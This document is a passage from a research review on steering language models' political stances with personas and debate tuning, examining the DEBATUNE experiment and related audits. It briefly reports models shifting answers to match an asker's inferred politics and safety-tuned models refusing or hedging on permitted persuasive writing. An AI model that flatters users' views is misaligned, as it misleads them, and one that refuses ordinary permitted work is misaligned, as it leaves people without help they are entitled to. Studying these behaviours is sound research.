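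Each model answered under 13 conditions. One was a baseline with no ideology, and in the other twelve the system prompt (the instructions a developer sets before a conversation starts) described a persona in 70 to 250 words. The personas were economically left-wing, economically right-wing, libertarian or authoritarian, each in moderate, stronger and extreme versions. The model had to answer every item with one of five labels, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". With ten repeats, this produced 7 × 13 × 70 × 10 = 63,700 answers.

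The analysis splits the variance of the scores, a measure of how widely they spread around their average, into four parts:

$$V_{\text{total}} = V_{\text{persona}} + V_{\text{model}} + V_{\text{persona}\times\text{model}} + V_{\text{rest}}$$

The persona part of the variance reflects how much average scores differ between personas across all models, and the model part reflects how much they differ between models across all personas. The part due to the combination of persona and model grows when models react differently to the same persona. On the economic axis, the persona accounted for 88.2% of the variance, the choice of model for 2.5% and the combination for 8.4%. On the society axis, the figures were 93.1%, 0.7% and 5.1%.

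These shares depend heavily on the personas the researchers choose. Suppose one model always scores five points further left than another, which makes the model variance 2.5², or 6.25. If two extreme personas produce average scores of 85 and 15, the persona variance is 35², or 1,225, and the choice of model accounts for 0.5% of the total. If two mild personas produce averages of 52 and 48, the persona variance is only 4, and the choice of model accounts for 61%. This is why Bućan and colleagues can report nearly the reverse of an earlier audit by Sakhawat and colleagues, which kept the persona fixed, varied the wording and attributed over 90% of the variance to the model.

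Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that they designed their personas to span the ideological range, which makes a high persona share partly inevitable. They argue that the low model share was not inevitable, because a model with rigid guardrails would have barely moved. This is only partly right, since widely spaced personas also shrink the model share. The sturdier finding is that every model moved. Averaged over the twelve personas, the shift from baseline ranged from 24 points (DeepSeek V3.1) to 33 points (Kimi K2), measured on the economic and society axes together. A politically neutral persona of the same length as the extreme ones moved DeepSeek only 4 points.

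### Direction, extremes and refusals

The models moved further in some directions than in others. The table shows averages for the most extreme persona of each kind. The last column is the distance left to the end of the economic axis, or of the society axis for the authoritarian and libertarian personas.

| Extreme persona | Points moved from baseline | Points short of the end |
|---|---|---|
| Economic left | 37.8 | 7.9 |
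| Economic right | 52.0 | 11.5 |
| Authoritarian | 49.3 | 17.1 |
| Libertarian | 25.5 | 27.3 |

The models moved further when pushed right than when pushed left, but this doesn't show that they are easier to push right. Six of the seven started on the economic left and all seven on the progressive side, so they had further to move in the other direction, and they got closer to the left end of the economic axis than to the right end. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of open models, also found stronger movement towards right-wing authoritarian positions, which the starting point may partly explain.

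Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, found a larger asymmetry without assigning any persona. They changed only the asker's stated identity, with openings such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." On 500 partisan poll questions, six models by default answered more like Democrats than Republicans 70% to 77% of the time. That share fell to between 14% and 43% for a conservative asker and rose to between 85% and 93% for a progressive one. On a measure that compares whole distributions of answers, the shift to the right was eight times the shift to the left. The asymmetry in the shares may simply reflect where the models started. A model that starts at 73% can gain at most 27 points and lose as many as 73, and the ratio of those limits is not far from the ratio of the actual shifts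 in share.

More extreme wording did not always produce a more extreme stance. Five of the seven models that Bućan and colleagues tested scored as less left-wing on the economic axis under the radical left-wing persona than under the milder version before it. The researchers take this as evidence against simple sycophancy, since a model that only mirrored its instructions would have kept moving left. But the questionnaire may have caused the reversal. A revolutionary who wants to abolish markets could disagree with an item about regulating them, and the scoring might count that answer as a move to the right.

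Models were also worse at adopting unusual combinations of views. In a smaller follow-up, Bućan and colleagues asked for a combined economic and social position. All seven models matched the progressive left and the traditional right more closely than the traditional left and the progressive right. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in eight open models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families. Excluding the smallest model, which answered at chance, models assigned an authoritarian left-wing persona gave left-wing answers on 74% of economic items but authoritarian answers on only 48% of social ones.

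Some of this failure is due to the test. In that persona, Gemma 3 27B rejected a statement about racial superiority by appealing to socialist equality and class solidarity. The questionnaire scores this answer as libertarian, although a real authoritarian socialist could easily have given it.

The models rarely refused in the audit. After one retry, only 10 of the 63,700 answers were missing, 6 of them because the model refused. Neutral answers fell from 38% at baseline to 2% under the radical left-wing persona and below 1% under the extreme authoritarian and libertarian ones. Requiring a label might have hidden some reluctance, so the researchers told DeepSeek that it could refuse, and it did so on 5 of 420 items. They did not run this check on the other six models.

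Refusals are more common in some other settings. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, put a short biography of the user before each question. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 18% of the time on the first attempt. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable answers to only 59% of these prompts even after retries, and its failures were more common when the user was conservative.

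### How steady the readings are

Evidence that political questionnaires are unreliable for language models predates this audit. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) examined the Political Compass Test, an online quiz with 62 statements and no neutral option. Of the twelve earlier studies that had given the test to models, ten forced the models to pick an answer. When they weren't forced, four of the ten models that Röttger and colleagues tested never gave a valid answer.

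Small changes in wording could also reverse a model's answer. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view". It contradicted itself in this way on 23 of the 62 statements. When the researchers asked for a blog post or opinion piece instead of a label, GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 statements, and the small model Mistral 7B did so on 23. Neither model switched the other way on any statement.

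Those models are long obsolete, but Debevc and colleagues found that the problem persists in newer ones. For each model and persona, they sampled 300 combinations of language (from 14), instructions, answer format and other details. On the test's scale from −10 to 10, the choice of language alone often shifted scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points. A model that always picked the first option would score 4.4 points towards authoritarianism, whatever the statements were.

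Debevc and colleagues cancelled that error by reversing the order of the options and labels and averaging the results. With this correction, a model that guesses at random, or always picks the same list position or answer key, scores at the exact centre of the map. A model that always agrees could still score well away from the centre, because the test attaches a political meaning to agreement. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, scored near the centre under every persona, and its individual answers went in the expected direction half the time, as expected by chance. A score near the centre may therefore indicate a moderate model or one that isn't responding to the questions.

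In the larger models, deliberate steering shifted scores much more than this noise did. Gemma 3 12B scored −2.7 on the economic axis by default, 6.9 as a free-market persona and −7.4 as a Marxist. The 14-point gap between the two personas is too large to be explained by wording, though a half-point difference between two models' default positions means little. This supports the main finding of Bućan and colleagues, although they used a single wording for each persona and tested only in English.

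When prompted to answer as a centrist, Gemma 3 27B mostly expressed the same left lean less strongly. It chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" on 21% of economic items, down from 61% by default, but the share of its answers that pointed left only fell from 71% to 64%.

Current models' answers still depend on how a question is worded. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-6 Luna, on pairs of questions that differed only in loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed the side taken by the seven open models in 24% of multiple-choice pairs and 10% of free-text pairs, compared with 7% and 1% for the three closed models. The open models' multiple-choice and free-text answers to matching questions took the same side only 71% of the time, so a multiple-choice audit is a rough guide to what a model will write.

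### Exaggerated partisans

A model can take the requested side and still overdo it. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, asked models where the two main American parties stand on issues such as health insurance, usually on a scale from 1 to 7. They compared the answers with where each party's supporters had placed themselves. Their measure of exaggeration, γ, satisfies

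$$\text{predicted}_R = \text{actual}_R + \gamma\,(\text{actual}_R - \text{actual}_D)$$

where R stands for Republicans and D for Democrats. A γ of 0 means no exaggeration. People who answered the same question averaged 0.44, GPT-4 averaged 0.89, and GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro averaged 1.66, all with wide variation. If Republicans actually average 4.5 and Democrats 3.5, people would place Republicans at about 4.9, GPT-4 at 5.4 and Gemini Pro at 6.2.

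This comparison isn't entirely fair, because the question asked about the party but the benchmark is its voters. A party's platform may well be more extreme than its supporters' views, so some of the gap may not be an error. But the same mismatch applied to people, and they exaggerated less than any of the six models.

Newer models still exaggerate partisan differences. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave models the demographic traits, party and ideology of real respondents. The gap between Democrats and Republicans was 2.2 times as wide in answers from OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol as in a survey, and 1.4 to 1.8 times as wide in answers from two open models. GPT-6.1 Sol answered all of a persona's questions at once, which may have made its answers more uniformly partisan. Telling the models that real people often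 hold mixed views did not solve the problem.

The contents of the persona matter too. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026), simulated partisans liked their own party and disliked the other far more than real partisans do. Removing only the persona's line about hostility between the parties reduced the gap between their feelings toward the two parties to the level in a national survey. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) describes the same tendency in simulated social media users, who overused partisan hashtags and emojis and were more toxic than real users.

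Partisans are often a poor source on what the other party thinks. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats greatly underestimated how much Republicans care about buying environmentally friendly products, while a chatbot instructed to be a Republican was far more accurate. Someone preparing for a debate might learn more about the other side from the chatbot than from their own party.

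Measures of stance control can't detect caricature, because a judge that only estimates how much of a text supports each side will give the top score to an exaggerated imitation of a partisan.

### What is left for training to add

If a paragraph in the system prompt can move a model across most of an axis with almost no refusals, fine-tuning has little left to gain on multiple-choice items. It is most likely to help with longer writing, where a model can claim to take a side and then add so many qualifications that it no longer does. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) contains 2.49 million writing requests, built from real users' prompts and covering 212 political issues. It grades each resulting text on a five-point scale that separates "only pro" texts from "mostly pro" ones, which are favourable but briefly mention the other side.

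When the request named an issue neutrally, at least half of GPT-4o mini's texts were "mostly pro" on 55 issues and "only pro" on 12. Framing the issue positively or negatively could move the eight models, all from 2024, to any stance on most issues, but strong default stances were harder to overcome. The model that graded the texts made most of its errors by confusing "only" with "mostly". Automatic grading is therefore least reliable at judging how much a text hedges, which is where fine-tuning has the most room to help.

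*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) found that no prompting technique changed models' stances on the blockade of Qatar or the oppression of Palestinians. Bućan and colleagues point out that whoever writes the system prompt can change a model's default position, but reaching a position that no prompt can elicit requires retraining or otherwise changing the model.

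None of these studies tested whether a model keeps an assigned stance through a conversation. The audit put the persona in the system prompt and collected single labels, and Macmillan-Scott and colleagues asked single questions without assigning a stance. So it remains unclear whether a model told to oppose mandatory organ donation would still oppose it after a user described a dying child, or after several rounds of good counterarguments. Training might help a model hold its position, but a model that ignored every counterargument would be a poor debating partner.

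These experiments also set a demanding baseline for debate tuning. Because a well-written persona can steer a model so far, beating the same model with no instructions or a one-line request is little evidence that tuning helps. A fairer test compares the tuned model with an untuned one given the best available prompt, with both writing full essays on the same topics and people checking the essays for hedging.

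## The debate-tuning experiment

Li and colleagues focused their 2024 experiment on longer writing, where a model has the most room to hedge. In their organ donation example, Vicuna 7B, an open chat model, ignored the user's religious concern and argued that donation is good. To correct such failures, the researchers had two copies of ChatGPT debate each other, kept one side's closing statement from each debate, and fine-tuned small open models on those statements, a method they call DEBATUNE.

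The tuned models are based on the 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. Today's models are far stronger, so the scores are a poor guide to what an assistant can do now. The comparisons remain more informative because the researchers also trained a model on undebated statements about the same topics, which shows what the debate adds.

### Topics and seed arguments

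The researchers first filtered and edited topics from existing debate collections, leaving about 200. Many collections were unsuitable because they contain statements hardly anyone would oppose, such as that it is wrong to destroy someone else's property. The researchers then gathered about a thousand more topics on subjects such as education, health, economics and ethics, removed near-duplicates, and reworded the rest so that each had clear sides for and against.

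This left 710 topics, 630 for training and 80 held out for testing. Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) used the set's topics for debates between simulated partisans in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* and found that the set had no material on racism.

The one-sentence arguments that GPT-3.5 wrote serve as seed arguments, and the main version of DEBATUNE uses three of the five for each side. With two sides per topic, the 630 training topics give 3,780 training examples and the 80 test topics give 480 test prompts. Each prompt contains a topic, a side to take and one seed argument.

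### From a seed argument to a training text

Each seed argument gets its own debate between two agents. For example, on the topic "Should there be more regulation on AI ethics and accountability?", one seed argument for the supporting side is "Ensuring AI systems prioritize human well-being and safety." Both agents receive the topic and the argument, and one must defend the argument while the other attacks it. The agents can be the same model with different instructions, and in the experiments both were GPT-3.5.

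The first agent opens:

$$s_{1,1} \sim p_{\theta_1}(s \mid t, p_t, a_{p_t})$$

Here $t$ is the topic, $p_t$ the supporting stance and $a_{p_t}$ the seed argument. The symbol ∼ means that the opening statement, $s_{1,1}$, is drawn at random from the texts that the first agent, $p_{\theta_1}$, might write given these three inputs. The statement might argue that companies under commercial pressure will release unsafe systems unless the law holds them liable for the harm.

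The second agent reads this statement and replies:

$$s_{2,1} \sim p_{\theta_2}(s \mid t, p_t, a_{p_t}, s_{1,1})$$

The formula still includes the supporting stance and its argument because the second agent has to attack them. The instruction to oppose them is in the prompt, not in the notation. The second agent might reply that regulators understand the technology less well than companies do, and that rules written for one generation of systems will hold back the next.

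In the second round, the first agent answers the objection, revises its statement and puts a question to its opponent, and the second agent responds in the same way. After $m$ rounds, the first agent writes a final statement with the whole exchange in view:

$$s_{p_t} \sim p_{\theta_1}(s \mid t, p_t, a_{p_t}, s_{1,1}, \ldots, s_{1,m}, s_{2,m})$$

In this example, the final statement might keep the point about commercial pressure and add that regulators can hire specialists and revise their rules. The agents never have to agree. Li and colleagues contrast this with earlier debate methods, in which models criticise each other's answers until they converge on one.

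A two-round debate produces five texts, and only the last becomes training data. ChatGPT therefore wrote about 18,900 texts across the 3,780 debates. The opponent's replies aren't used as training texts for the other side, which has its own seed arguments and debates.

### The training objective

The researchers then adjust the small model's parameters, θ, to make the final statements as probable as possible:

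$$\max_{\theta} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \left[ \log p_{\theta}(s_{p_t,i} \mid t, p_t, a_{p_t,i}) + \log p_{\theta}(s_{n_t,i} \mid t, n_t, a_{n_t,i}) \right]$$

$T$ is the number of training topics (630), $k$ is the number of arguments per side (3), and $n_t$ is the stance against topic $t$. The first term in the brackets is for a supporting statement and the second is for an opposing one. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with no reward model and no human raters. The training run was short, with about 90 parameter updates from three passes over the data at 128 examples per step.

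The small model is trained to turn a topic, a side and an argument into a single polished statement. Its training data doesn't include the debates, and nothing in the training teaches it to answer an opponent. The researchers also didn't test whether it keeps its side when a user argues back.

Training on both sides of every topic is meant to teach the model to follow the prompt. A model that ignored which side the prompt asked for could do no better than split its probability evenly between supporting and opposing texts, which would add ln 2, or about 0.69, to its log loss on every statement. A model that follows the prompt avoids this added loss.

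However, the prompt reveals the side twice, in the stance and in the seed argument. A model could avoid the penalty by expanding whatever argument it receives, without learning what "against" means. The test prompts have the same form, so the test can't distinguish a model that has learned to take sides from one that has learned to elaborate.

### Two scores from GPT-4

GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, graded the results in two ways. The first measure, Response Quality, compares two models' answers to the same prompt. GPT-4 gives each answer a score from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. It does so twice with the order reversed, because model judges can favour an answer for its position. The researchers count the wins, ties and losses and calculate

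$$\text{Score} = \frac{n_{\text{win}} - n_{\text{lose}}}{n_{\text{all}}} + 1$$

A score of 1 means the two models did equally well, 2 means the first model won on every prompt, and 0 means it lost on every prompt. Each comparison between two models used 160 prompts, two per test topic. DEBATUNE-7B beat Vicuna 7B on 135 prompts, tied on 19 and lost on 6, for a score of (135 − 6)/160 + 1, or 1.81.

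This measure has a weakness for persuasive writing. The researchers want statements with detailed explanations and evidence, but they don't report checking whether the evidence is real. Because GPT-4 gives more detailed statements higher scores, an invented statistic could easily raise a score.

The second measure, Controversy Controllability, is a blind test of stance control in which GPT-4 estimates the percentage of a text's arguments on each side. A text counts as good if it sticks strictly to the requested side, ideally with 100% of its arguments there, though the researchers do not specify a cut-off. They calculate the share of good texts separately for supporting and opposing prompts, then average the two.

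Hiding the requested side from the judge is sensible, because a judge that knows the side might read a vague text as taking it. *Stance Drift* (2026) has a similar design, in which a model writes up to 100 words for an assigned stance and the stance is then recovered from the text with a multiple-choice question.

A strict standard may also reject good writing. An opponent of mandatory donation could begin by granting that transplants save lives and then argue that the state still has no right to take organs. If GPT-4 counts the first sentence as 10% support, the text could fail. Nie and colleagues found that models tend to misread concessions.

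### Most of the gain is on the opposing side

The researchers report the scores as proportions, which convert exactly into numbers of texts because there were 240 supporting and 240 opposing prompts. All the models in this table are versions of Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on different text.

| Fine-tuning data | Good texts, supporting side (of 240) | Good texts, opposing side (of 240) | Total (of 480) | Score |
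|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chat conversations (Vicuna 7B) | 216 | 191 | 407 | 0.848 |
| ChatGPT statements on the topics, no debate | 227 | 195 | 422 | 0.879 |
| One round of debate | 229 | 228 | 457 | 0.952 |
| Two rounds (DEBATUNE-7B) | 230 | 235 | 465 | 0.969 |
| Three rounds | 232 | 231 | 463 | 0.965 |

DEBATUNE-7B produced 58 more good texts than Vicuna, 44 of them opposing the statement. Fine-tuning on undebated statements added only 15 good texts, 11 of them supporting, so the model remained almost as poor at opposing a statement as Vicuna. One round of debate added the other 43, 40 of them opposing, and nearly removed the difference between the sides.

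Debate accounted for most of the gain in stance control, but most of the gain in Response Quality came from training on statements of the kind the test asks for. Against Vicuna, the model trained on undebated statements already scored 1.64 on Response Quality, and two rounds of debate raised this only to 1.81.

Eight of the nine untuned models in the study also did better on the supporting side. This might be because the topics are worded so that the supporting side sounds more agreeable, or because chat models tend to go along with whatever statement they are given. Rewording the topics would help separate these explanations. For example, "Organ donation should be mandatory" could become "Organ donation should be voluntary", so that an argument for mandatory donation would be on the opposing side.

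The exception was Llama 2 Chat 7B, which produced good texts for only 150 of the 480 prompts (a score of 0.313), 47 supporting and 103 opposing. The 13-billion-parameter version did so for 157. Li and colleagues attribute the low scores to Meta's safety training, which made these models refuse or give safe, middle-ground answers. A refusal counts as a failure even where the developer intended it, so the score reflects Meta's policy as well as the model's ability.

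### Did the debate do the work?

One round of debate improves the score by 35 texts over no debate, about four times the standard error of the difference. A second round adds only 8 texts, about 1.3 times the standard error, and the difference between Vicuna and the undebated topic data is about as uncertain. These multiples are rough because the texts come in groups of six per topic. The results support having a debate, but they don't show that two rounds are better than one.

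Other results also look noisy. With two rounds of debate, training on one argument per side gave 448 good texts, three gave 465 and five gave 448. It is hard to see why five arguments would be worse than three. The 13-billion-parameter version of DEBATUNE scored 455, below the smaller one, although GPT-4 preferred its writing in 43 comparisons and the smaller model's in 16. The researchers chose two rounds and three arguments by comparing scores on the same 80 test topics used for the headline result, which probably inflates that result slightly.

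The researchers offer two explanations for the effect of debate. An agent that strays from its side is rebuked by its opponent and corrects itself in the final statement, and an agent that has faced objections learns to answer them in advance. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment doesn't test them. A simpler possibility is that revision alone may improve the statements. The researchers could have tested this by asking ChatGPT to revise each statement twice without an opponent, reminding it to stick to its side. If a model trained on those revisions also produced about 460 good texts, the opponent would be unnecessary.

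It would also help to know how often the training statements passed GPT-4's test. The model trained on undebated statements failed on 45 of 240 opposing prompts. If ChatGPT's undebated statements hedged about as often, the small model was reproducing ChatGPT's hedging, and removing the hedged statements before training might work as well as debate. It would also require generating less text, since each debate takes five texts to produce one.

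The experiment did not test ChatGPT, even though ChatGPT wrote all the training texts. It also did not test any untuned model with a carefully written system prompt, so it is unclear whether DEBATUNE would beat a well-instructed Vicuna.

### The human check

Human raters judged that 87 of 100 DEBATUNE-7B texts stuck strictly to the requested side, compared with 40 of 100 for Vicuna. This result is less decisive than it sounds because the samples were not random. The researchers expected few failures, so for each model they took every text that GPT-4 had marked as a failure and filled the rest of the hundred with randomly chosen passes. Vicuna's sample therefore had 73 failures and 27 passes, while DEBATUNE-7B's had 15 failures and 85 passes.

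| | Vicuna 7B | DEBATUNE-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Texts GPT-4 had failed | 73 | 15 |
| Texts GPT-4 had passed | 27 | 85 |
| People's verdict: good | 40 | 87 |
| People's verdict: hard to judge | 7 | 2 |
| People's verdict: bad | 53 | 11 |

Suspected failures made up nearly three quarters of Vicuna's sample, compared with 15% of its total output. The 47-point gap therefore mostly reflects GPT-4's verdicts and is weak evidence of how often the models fail in general.

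The totals still allow an estimate if we assume that people agreed with GPT-4 on every pass. In that case, all 27 of Vicuna's sampled passes were good, as were 13 of its 73 flagged failures. For DEBATUNE-7B, all 85 passes and 2 of the 15 flagged failures were good. Applying these corrections to the full test gives Vicuna 420 good texts out of 480 (87.5%) and DEBATUNE-7B 467 (97.3%), which narrows the gap to about 10 points. On the same assumption, people confirmed 73% of GPT-4's failures for both models, so GPT-4 was somewhat too strict but apparently not biased towards either.

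The assumption matters a lot for Vicuna, because each of its 27 sampled passes represents about 15 in the full set. If people had rejected just three of them, the estimate for Vicuna would drop to 79%. Li and colleagues do not break down the human verdicts this way, or report how many people took part and how often they agreed. A random sample of 100 prompts, with both models' texts on each, would have been much easier to interpret.

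### A model can score well by repeating the prompt

Alpaca 7B, an early chat model, had the highest Controversy Controllability of any untuned model, with 437 good texts (0.910). The model trained on undebated statements had 422. But Alpaca had the lowest Response Quality of all the models, losing 157 of 160 comparisons with DEBATUNE-7B. The researchers read its texts and found that it tended to repeat the argument in the prompt and add very little.

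They report this themselves and give it as a reason to use both measures. But they average each measure separately and don't report how many texts both passed on stance and were well written. A set of statements could therefore score well on both averages even if its best-written texts hedged.

The supplied argument may also have caused some of the steering. *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2026) tested this effect on five open models with 30 historical, political and religious questions. The models answered each question first without any arguments, then after reading three to seven short arguments for one side. No prompt told them to take a side.

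OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answered "yes" to 4 of the 30 questions on its own and to 18 when given the arguments in a single paragraph. Llama 3.3 70B went from 3 to 13. Agreement with the side the arguments supported rose or stayed the same in every setting, but most answers overall stayed negative or neutral. The effect generally weakened when Cisneros-Velarde replaced the arguments with ones from other questions, which suggests that the content mattered and that the models were not just pleasing the user.

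Every DEBATUNE prompt contains such an argument, but users often don't give one. Someone who types "write me a speech against mandatory organ donation" gives a side but no reason. A fuller test would include prompts with only a side, prompts with only an argument, and prompts whose argument contradicts the requested side. The last kind would show directly whether the model follows the argument or the side.

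### Side effects on other tasks

The researchers also report that training on debates makes models better at following instructions in general. They tested this by further training two finished chat models, Vicuna 7B and WizardLM 7B, on the debate data alone. The table gives results on four common benchmarks. In the first, GPT-4 compares the tuned model's answers with the original's on 218 varied instructions. The second averages four tests covering knowledge, reasoning, common sense and truthfulness. AlpacaEval automatically compares the model's answers with those of an older model, and MT-Bench covers multi-turn conversations.

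| Model | Head-to-head score | Average of four tests | AlpacaEval win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 1.00 | 57.95 | 73.10 | 6.07 |
| + one argument per side | 1.22 | 58.47 | 79.70 | 5.90 |
| + three arguments per side | 1.26 | 57.77 | 78.76 | 6.13 |
| WizardLM 7B | 1.00 | 57.09 | 66.08 | 5.56 |
| + one argument per side | 1.37 | 57.72 | 74.04 | 5.57 |
| + three arguments per side | 1.34 | 57.46 | 71.20 | 5.70 |

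Li and colleagues write that the tuned models beat the originals on all four measures. This is true for WizardLM, though one of the gains was only 0.01. It is not true for Vicuna, because one tuned version scored lower than the original on MT-Bench and the other scored lower on the average of four tests. All four tuned models also scored lower on HellaSwag, the common-sense test within that average.

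The tuned models clearly improved only on the two benchmarks in which an automatic judge compares whole answers. The fuller, more confident style they learned from ChatGPT probably helped there. On tests with fixed answers, their scores changed only slightly, some up and some down, as expected after training on 630 topics that teach few new facts. The researchers do not report whether the tuning changed which side a model takes when the user doesn't request one. This would be worth checking because fine-tuning on political text can affect a model's other answers.

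### What the experiment has to do with diverse people

Li and colleagues present the work as a way to help language models speak for different groups, especially minorities, but nothing in the experiment represents a group. Human evaluators judged whether a text stuck to its side, and no one was asked whether a text stated their own view.

A stance against a topic isn't necessarily a minority view, and may well be the majority's. Most of the European students surveyed disagreed with mandatory organ procurement, so if they are any guide, Vicuna failed to state the common view in the organ donation example. Many people also hold positions that are neither simply for nor simply against. A two-sided dataset leaves these out, including the mixed view on gun control that Poole-Dayan and colleagues found.

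The arguments are equally narrow. If a dataset entry on England's opt-out law had five seed arguments against the law, each expressing one of the health staff's twelve sub-themes, its coverage could not exceed 5/12, or 0.42. With the three arguments that DEBATUNE uses, the limit would be 0.25. Debate adds little breadth, because every statement defends the seed argument it started from, and an opponent running on the same model can raise only objections that model would think of. Li and colleagues name their reliance on ChatGPT as the main limitation, but their concern is whether weaker models could produce equally good debates.

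Users can still supply their own arguments, and the method is most useful when they do. The nurse writing to parliament, for example, could supply a reason and get a letter that sticks to it. DEBATUNE's results are encouraging for this purpose, apart from the risk of invented evidence.

A model needs more than this to speak for a group, starting with arguments that people wrote. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SAD*, criticise the DEBATUNE data as synthetic and offer 392,822 dialogues on 20,619 topics from Change My View, a Reddit forum where users try to change each other's opinions. Five annotators labelled each contribution as supporting or opposing the topic, with good agreement (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect).

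Human-written dialogues are an improvement because they at least show how people argue. But they don't show who those people are, and someone arguing on a forum to change minds may not hold the view they defend. A model tuned on these dialogues would sound more like Reddit users in general than like a particular group, such as Catholics or nurses.

A better reference would record what people privately think alongside what they say in argument. *DEBATE* (2025) describes such a benchmark, covering 107 topics that divide Americans, such as whether euthanasia can be justified. Participants in groups of four stated their private opinions, wrote public posts, talked with each other and then gave their private opinions again. A model that simulates one of these people can be compared with more than the side the person took, including whether the discussion changed the person's mind.

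Members of the group also have to judge the result. In *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024), comedians assessed language models as writing tools and found that the models made only shallow adjustments when prompted to reflect identities outside the dominant culture. A stance judge would have missed this, because the problem was that the writing felt inauthentic. The comedians also complained that moderation blocked topics that matter to people of colour, which supports the worry about refusals that motivated DEBATUNE. Jokes differ from policy statements, but members of a group could judge statements just as directly.

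Researchers could ask religious opponents of a mandatory organ donation law to write down their reasons, then show them several unlabelled statements and ask which they would sign. The statements would come from a debate-tuned model, an untuned model with a careful prompt, and another member of the same group. The group member's statement is needed as a baseline because people often reject statements by members of their own group, so not everyone would sign even a perfect model's statement.

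The follow-up work has not repeated the tuning. Bandaru and colleagues reused the topics and rewrote the seed arguments by hand, and Liu and colleagues built different data. A replication would need only 3,780 short texts and about 90 training steps. Running it on a current model, with a control in which ChatGPT revises its statements without an opponent, would show whether the debate is worth the extra effort.

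## Experiments in which models debate each other or people

Debate tuning assumes that a debate strengthens each side's case without changing its position. Li and colleagues did not report whether ChatGPT's stance changed during the debates that produced their training texts. Other researchers have tracked debaters' positions turn by turn, and in several of their experiments the assigned position weakened as the debate went on.

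### Drift towards the model's own leaning

Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, had a version of GPT-3.5 write biographies for 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats with opposing views on gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. They staged debates between a Republican, a Democrat and a "default" agent whose only instruction was "You are an American". Before the debate and after each round, every agent rated how serious the problem was from 0 to 10, outside the conversation.

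The partisans' ratings moved towards the default agent's, which barely changed. On three of the topics the default agent leaned towards the Democrat's view, so the Republican's ratings moved the most. On illegal immigration the default agent leaned neither way, and both partisans moved towards the middle. Most of the movement came in the first round.

This could be ordinary persuasion, since two of the three debaters often started on the same side. But when Taubenfeld and colleagues removed the default agent, the partisans still moved towards the position it had held. Pairs of Republicans became more moderate when they debated each other, as did pairs of Democrats. People tend to become more extreme in such discussions. The researchers cite a study in which groups of like-minded English voters became more polarised after discussing policy.

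In the most direct test, the researchers fine-tuned the agents' underlying model, Mistral 7B, on 2,000 answers from a Republican agent, which had answered 100 political questions 20 times each. Agents with the same biographies then drifted towards a more Republican position, so in these old models the training determined where an agent ended up, although the biography in the prompt set where it started. In the debate about racism, the default agent's final rating fell from 8.4 to between 5.1 and 1.9, depending on how many parameters the training could change. Larger shifts reduced the model's general ability more. Adding direct preference optimisation brought the rating down to 0.4 and lowered scores on two general tests by only about two points each.

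Bandaru and colleagues ran similar debates in 2025, using topics from the DEBATUNE set, five newer models and ten rounds of argument. A model judge rated each statement from 1 to 7, so the result did not depend on agents rating themselves. Republican agents again moved towards the Democrats, who mostly stayed where they were. Unlike Taubenfeld and colleagues, they found that agents from the same party sometimes grew more extreme. They tested this with only one model, Llama 3.2, and the different wording of the topics may also have affected the result.

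Their result on closing statements matters most for debate tuning, because DEBATUNE trains on nothing else. They measured how far a debater's final statement returned to its opening position:

$$R = \frac{A_{\text{mean}} - A_{\text{final}}}{A_{\text{mean}} - A_{\text{first}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{first}}$ and $A_{\text{final}}$ are the ratings of the opening and final statements, and $A_{\text{mean}}$ is the average rating in between. A value of 1 means the debater returned fully to its opening position, and a negative value means it moved even further away. Republican agents averaged −2.18 when the researchers asked for a closing statement and −0.03 when they asked for just another round. At −2.18, a Republican agent that opened at 2 and averaged 3 in the middle rounds would close at about 5.2.

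The size of this figure is unreliable because the ratio becomes very large whenever the middle rounds stay close to the opening. The closing prompt also asked agents to reflect any shifts in their opinions, which encourages them to report one. Li and colleagues instead told their agents to follow the given stance. The wording of the closing prompt can undo ten rounds of argument, so developers should check closing statements before training on them.

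### Do models argue worse for a side they don't favour?

A debater could stick to its side but argue it badly. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested this on moral dilemmas and public controversies in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They asked o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each question several times in different wordings, and kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently. The models then debated in pairs, each arguing both sides, and Claude 3.5 Haiku picked the winners.

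All four models did better when defending the answer they gave by default. This seems to disadvantage minority views, which models seldom give by default. But GPT-5 also compared individual arguments by the same model, without being told which answer that model gave by default. It rated the arguments against the default answer as clearer, more relevant and generally better supported by evidence.

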